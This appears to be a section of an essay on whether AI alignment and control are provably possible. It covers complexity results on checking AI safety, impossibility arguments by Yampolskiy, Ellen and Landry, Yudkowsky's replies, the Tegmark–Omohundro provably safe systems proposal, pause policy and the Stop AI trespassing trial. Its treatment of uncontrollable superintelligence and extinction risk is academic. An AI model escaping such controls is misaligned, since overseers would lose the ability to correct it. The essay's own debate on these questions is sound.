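Now that ETH is known to be false, it seems reasonable to be somewhat less confident that P ≠ NP, though the drop should be much smaller than a calculation from Williams's figures alone would give. ETH implies P ≠ NP, so his 80% for P ≠ NP consisted of 70% for ETH being true and 10% for P ≠ NP with ETH false. Removing the 70% leaves that 10% and the 20% he gave to P = NP, which would reduce his confidence in P ≠ NP to one third. But this calculation ignores how ETH failed. A barely subexponential algorithm is what one might expect to find if P ≠ NP, and it would be a strange first discovery if 3SAT were really easy.

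A faster algorithm for a decidable problem would not affect proofs of undecidability. Turing's proof that no procedure solves the halting problem, for example, does not depend on any assumption about running times.

### Hardness results about checking AI

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The coNP-complete problems are the NP-complete ones with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would also prove that P = NP. Yao's theorem that checking a certain kind of AI for safety is at least as hard as a coNP-complete problem therefore still implies that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method gives the right verdict on every such AI. The new algorithms don't provide a tractable checker in Agarwal's sense either.

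But these theorems don't show that checking takes exponential time. Showing that always required a further assumption, usually ETH. Someone who says that verifying an AI is "exponentially hard" now has to name a different assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies at most that checking takes nearly exponential time.

In practice, the refutation does not help a safety checker, because on an input with 100 variables the new algorithms try every possibility. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, and engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems with software that would take exponential time on the worst inputs. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm will never beat that software. Neither the old hypothesis nor its failure establishes whether checking the safety of a real AI system is one of the manageable cases.

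Some limits that researchers have proved for AI safeguards are conditional too, because they assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

### Assumptions that became theorems

Unproved assumptions sometimes turn out to be right. In 2016, Fortnow named the unique games conjecture alongside SETH as a strong assumption. The conjecture is that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is NP-hard to tell whether one can satisfy nearly all the conditions or hardly any. OpenAI's models proved it, with a check in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported. Three weeks after that report, OpenAI refuted ETH.

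The proof strengthened results that had depended on the unique games conjecture. One of these results concerns choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. A simple method repeatedly takes a line with no chosen end and chooses both of its ends. Any solution must include at least one of the two, so this method never chooses more than twice the minimum number of points. Researchers had shown that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. Ruling out a fast method with such a guarantee now requires only the assumption that P ≠ NP.

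The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture became a theorem in November 2026. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had suggested in 2009 that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on data without structure. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits after reading the string T times. The theorem implies that, for most strings, an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's chance of answering yes with a number of reads bounded by a fixed power of T.

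The reason is that this chance is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial is either nearly constant or has at least one influential bit, meaning a bit that noticeably changes the polynomial's value when flipped. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value and repeat. The degree limits the total influence, and each read uses some of it up. After a moderate number of reads, the remaining polynomial is nearly constant on most strings, and the computer can report its average.

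This doesn't contradict Shor's factoring algorithm, which relies on a repeating pattern that almost no random string has. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of running a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof passed Lean's checks, and Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it. Any theorem that assumed the conjecture now holds without that assumption.

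## Who must prove what while the question is open

Aaronson and Ambainis waited 17 years for a proof of their conjecture, and nobody had to decide anything important in the meantime. But companies are already trying to build AGI, even though nobody has proved whether people can keep it safe. Much of the dispute is therefore about which side should have to prove its case, and what everyone should do until then.

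### Checking first

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. He objects that AI safety researchers have skipped this step. He knew of no proof or rigorous argument that anyone could control advanced AI, even in principle.

Computer scientists often ask early whether a problem is solvable, but they rarely wait for the answer before working on it. George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947 for problems such as finding the cheapest way to supply a set of factories. Industry relied on it for more than thirty years before Leonid Khachiyan proved, in 1979, that such problems can always be solved quickly. A negative answer doesn't usually stop the work either. Seventy years after Turing's theorem about halting, Microsoft researchers built a tool called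 Terminator that proved halting for many of the small programs that run printers and other devices.

Yampolskiy is wrong about the practice in other fields, but he has a better argument for checking first whether a problem can be solved. A failed attempt at a scheduling program wastes some time and money, whereas he thinks people will get only one chance to control a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, that would justify checking first even if no other field did.

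He also claims more than he can support without a proof. He says in his introduction that the control problem "is not solvable", but at the start of the next section he writes that "we currently don't know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence. The second statement is more defensible. He concentrates on the hardest version of the problem because a solution to it would also handle the easier versions. That is reasonable for someone looking for a solution, but a proof that the hardest version is unsolvable wouldn't show that the easier ones are too. Even if nobody can control a superintelligence that rewrites itself, people may still be able to control a less powerful system that doesn't.

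### Ellen's two arguments

Ellen begins with a base rate: most engineering problems that one can specify, as lists of things somebody wants all at once, have no solution. People don't notice this because they mostly hear about solved problems.

Ellen's claim sounds like the theorem that almost all yes-or-no questions about the whole numbers have no program that answers them. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can all be put in a numbered list, but no such list can contain every possible question. Descriptions in words are finite strings too, so almost all of those questions are also impossible to state. Ellen's claim is about problems people can specify, and the theorem doesn't give the share of those that are unsolvable.

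One of Ellen's own examples suggests why the share may not matter much. Engineers would like a database spread over several computers to always answer, and always with the latest value, even when the connection between the computers fails. Suppose there are two computers and the connection is down. A customer changes an address on the first, and a clerk then looks it up on the second. The second computer has not received the change, so whatever its design, it must either give the old address or give no answer.

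Engineers responded by giving up part of what they wanted. A bank can let a disconnected cash machine pay out small sums and correct the accounts later. An unsolvable specification may be very close to a solvable one that is nearly as useful. Landry has compared aligned AGI to a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine", which would run forever, rewrite itself and keep all its effects beneficial to everyone everywhere. Such a machine may well be impossible, but most people would settle for less, and Ellen's own standard of safety requires only that conditions on Earth stay survivable.

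Ellen also warns against trusting famous researchers who say safety must be achievable. David Hilbert, for example, declared "We must know. We will know!" in Königsberg on 8 September 1930, the day after Gödel had announced his theorem there. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to famous researchers who say safety is impossible.

The second argument is from precaution. If a mistake could kill everyone, the people who want to build AGI should have to show that it is safe. In the same way, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and regulators don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

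How much the builders must show depends on the stakes. Suppose success would bring a benefit B, disaster would cause a loss L, and not building would bring neither. Building is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of disaster is below B/(B + L). If the loss is 999 times as large as the benefit, the chance has to be below one in a thousand, and the builders should supply the evidence that it is.

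I find nothing in this rule about whether safe AGI is possible in principle.

Precaution is a good reason to require AGI builders to show that their systems are safe, but it is no evidence that safe AGI is impossible, because it would apply just as strongly if safe AGI were merely very difficult. Even if someone proved that some safe AGI could exist, a company would still have to show that its own system was one of the safe ones.

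### The stronger claim

In 2008, Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on those who call friendly AI impossible, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He argued that their claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, and "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." The claim also covers every possible mind, including human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. Still, he thought the most likely outcome was that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time.

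Yudkowsky also distinguished two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy reprints one example, in which a young Yudkowsky insists that nobody can prove an AI correct.

In 2022 Yudkowsky, by then among the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote that none of his case depended on alignment being impossible in principle. He thought people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. He feared that they would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, without the textbook.

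Yudkowsky is right that a claim about every approach needs a great deal of support, but its logical form doesn't make it unlikely. The claim that some whole number has a square that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 could be proved with a single example, yet no such number exists.

The claim that safe AGI is possible also contains a universal claim, because it means that some design will stay safe in every situation it meets. An AGI that behaves well for a year is therefore only a candidate for Yudkowsky's counterexample. Confirming it requires either a proof or a judgement that the remaining risk is small enough.

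### Proofs that an aligned superintelligence exists

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something exists without finding it, which is called a nonconstructive proof. In 1988 Michael Fellows and Michael Langston proved that a fast method exists for deciding whether a network can be arranged in space with none of its loops knotted, when nobody knew any method, fast or slow. One writer has offered a "nonconstructive existence proof" of aligned superintelligence.

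The argument's premise is that a group of wise human advisers could steer the world to a good outcome. The advisers receive finite information and give finite advice, so someone could in principle write a table with the right advice for every possible input. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would do exactly as well as the advisers. So if people could bring about a good outcome, some AI could too.

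The argument is valid given its premises, but no one could build the table. Even for a 300-bit input, it would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, and filling them in would require already knowing the right advice. The argument therefore counts only against the most extreme impossibility claim, that no mathematically possible program would be aligned.

A critic objected that a table is static, whereas a superintelligence would keep changing itself and would hardly be superintelligent if it never explored or improved. The author replied that an AI able to outperform people at everything must also be better than them at leaving things alone. The critic accepted that this makes aligned superintelligence probably possible, if "aligned" only means not making the world notably worse. That definition includes an AI that switches itself off, which no company is trying to build.

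The critic also suggested that physics might contain a trap that only a very advanced civilization could reach, such as an experiment that looks safe to any careful reasoner but destroys everything nearby. If so, people might be safe only as long as they stayed less capable. Nobody can rule this out by studying programs, but that is hardly a reason to expect such a trap.

The proof doesn't address Landry and Ellen's argument. It treats an AI as a list of inputs and outputs, while they are worried about the mines, factories and chemicals needed to keep the hardware running. Ellen makes the same objection to a simpler argument for possibility, that someone could simulate the wisest and kindest people at 10,000 times normal speed, fast enough to do a year's work in under an hour. The simulated people would run on hardware that doesn't need what human bodies need. Another objection is that power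 changes people, so someone who is kind at normal speed may not be kind after gaining so much power.

### Provably safe systems

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more practical scheme in which powerful AI systems would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. Specially designed chips would not run anything else. Since people can't read a neural network well enough to prove much about it, other AI systems would first extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program.

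The plan is attractive mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Even if a hostile AI wrote both the program and the proof, a small, reliable checker would reject the proof if it contained a false step. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because the checker can reject every program submitted without a proof. AI systems have also become far better at writing long formal proofs since 2023, which makes this part of the plan much more realistic.

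The harder part is deciding what to prove. For a machine that makes DNA to order, it is fairly easy to prove that the software will never make a sequence on a given list. Proving that it will never make one that harms people would require a precise and correct model of how any DNA sequence affects the human body. Nobody has such a model, and for an AGI acting in the world at large, the model would have to cover much more than biology. Proofs about a chip's design also assume that the factory followed the design and that nobody has tampered with the chip since. Researchers have rewritten small networks trained on narrow tasks as ordinary programs, but those networks are a long way from a language model.

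The programme may still succeed, but these objections show that "provably safe" would mean safe if the model of the world is right. Proofs of impossibility have the same limitation. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue informally that their approach is "the only path to controllable AGI", which is itself a claim that no other approach can work.

### A pause or a permanent limit

If safe AGI is an unsolved problem, it makes sense to pause development until somebody solves it. If it is unsolvable, a pause only delays the disaster, and people would need a permanent limit. They should then also stop funding alignment, except for work that helps them understand the danger or make weaker systems safer.

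The two policies can look the same for a long time. If a law forbids AGI until its builders show that it is safe, and nobody ever can, the law becomes a permanent ban without anyone having to prove impossibility first. The policies have different effects when a pause ends on a fixed date, or when officials accept inadequate evidence of safety. Landry and Ellen have particular reason to worry about inadequate evidence, because the harm they predict could take centuries to appear, and a system could pass every test in the meantime.

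A permanent ban on something that people could have made safe would give up its benefits forever, including any cures it might have led to. But wrongly allowing it could lead to extinction, which, unlike a ban, can't be reversed. This favours a limit that stays in place until there is strong evidence for lifting it, rather than a permanent ban.

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 asks for something close to a conditional pause. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four advocacy groups want a court order barring five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from building or releasing new models. The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about the technology. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) describes the halt as lasting until the companies can address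 the risks. The groups allege that the companies can't prevent catastrophic harm. This is a claim about the companies today, so accepting it doesn't require believing that safe AGI is impossible.

### Stop AI in court

The protest group Stop AI goes further and calls for a complete end to AGI development. Ellen relied partly on the impossibility argument to defend the group's blockades of OpenAI in 2024. In court and to reporters, the protesters have mostly made the simpler claim that extinction is a serious and immediate risk.

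On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

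Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering for 40 years, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She planned to plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, as Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Her lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the danger, but a court quashed the subpoena.

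In California, the defendant bears the burden of proof for this defence. Kaufmyn would have had to show that she probably acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and reasonably believed that the blockade was necessary. The impossibility argument is poorly suited to this because Landry estimates that AGI would kill everyone within 500 years, and a danger on that timescale is hard to present as an emergency. Kaufmyn, however, spoke to KQED of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years".

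In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her sentence was 14 days less time served, or about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She began serving it on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. The jury ruled only on her conduct at OpenAI's door, so the verdict has no bearing on whether AGI can be safe.

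### Developers content with 99.9%

Some people who want to stop AGI hope that a rigorous impossibility proof would change the politics. One advocate imagines a senator telling a chief executive that, according to the proof, neither the company nor anyone else can ever guarantee human control. A sceptic replied that the executive would say one of the proof's assumptions doesn't apply to the company's system.

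The executive could also accept the proof and carry on. Even if nobody can be certain that an AI is aligned, a developer could still be 99.9% sure, and many would go ahead on that basis. Anyone who would refuse to launch an AGI without a mathematical guarantee is already unlikely to launch one, since nobody has such a guarantee now. Persuading governments to require a guarantee would achieve most of what the campaigners want, whether or not one is possible.

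There are good reasons to want more than a 99.9% chance that a system is safe. A one in a thousand chance of killing everyone alive means about eight million expected deaths. If companies released a thousand such systems and the risks were independent, the chance that all of them were safe would be only 37%. But these arguments are about how much risk is acceptable, and they don't need an impossibility theorem. To change the mind of a developer who accepts some risk, a theorem would have to show that the risk can't be made small, which is much harder than showing that it can't be zero.

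Even a conclusive proof may not reach the people who make decisions. In 1897, fifteen years after Lindemann proved that nobody can square the circle, the Indiana House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill based on an amateur's claim to have done it. The state senate shelved the bill after a visiting mathematician explained the problem.

### Why some people should look for a proof anyway

Ellen points out that AI safety researchers usually describe a danger, propose solutions and then find faults in them. They rarely ask whether any control system could handle the danger. A field that puts nearly all its effort into finding a solution may be slow to notice if none exists.

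There is a case for correcting this even if the majority doesn't change its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on alignment, that there is a 5% chance the problem is unsolvable, and that ten people who spent a decade looking for a proof would have a 10% chance of finding one if the problem is unsolvable. Their search would take 100 person-years and have a 0.5% chance of success. Success would save the other 990 people their next decade of work, or 9,900 person-years, so the expected saving is about 50 person-years. On these figures, the search takes more research time than it saves. It is worth doing only if a proof would also make people less likely to build a fatal system, so the doubts about whether developers would listen matter a great deal.

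Trying to prove that alignment is impossible could be useful even if the attempt fails. It requires defining alignment, which few people on either side have done precisely, and the step where the proof breaks down may suggest a way to build something safe. A proof might also cover only one kind of system, such as neural networks trained with today's methods. Developers would then have a reason to look for another kind, although one commenter warned that ruling out the atomic bomb would leave the hydrogen bomb.

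A prize could fund such work without anyone deciding in advance which side is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that settles P versus NP in either direction. A similar prize for AI would first need a statement of the problem that both Landry and his critics accepted.
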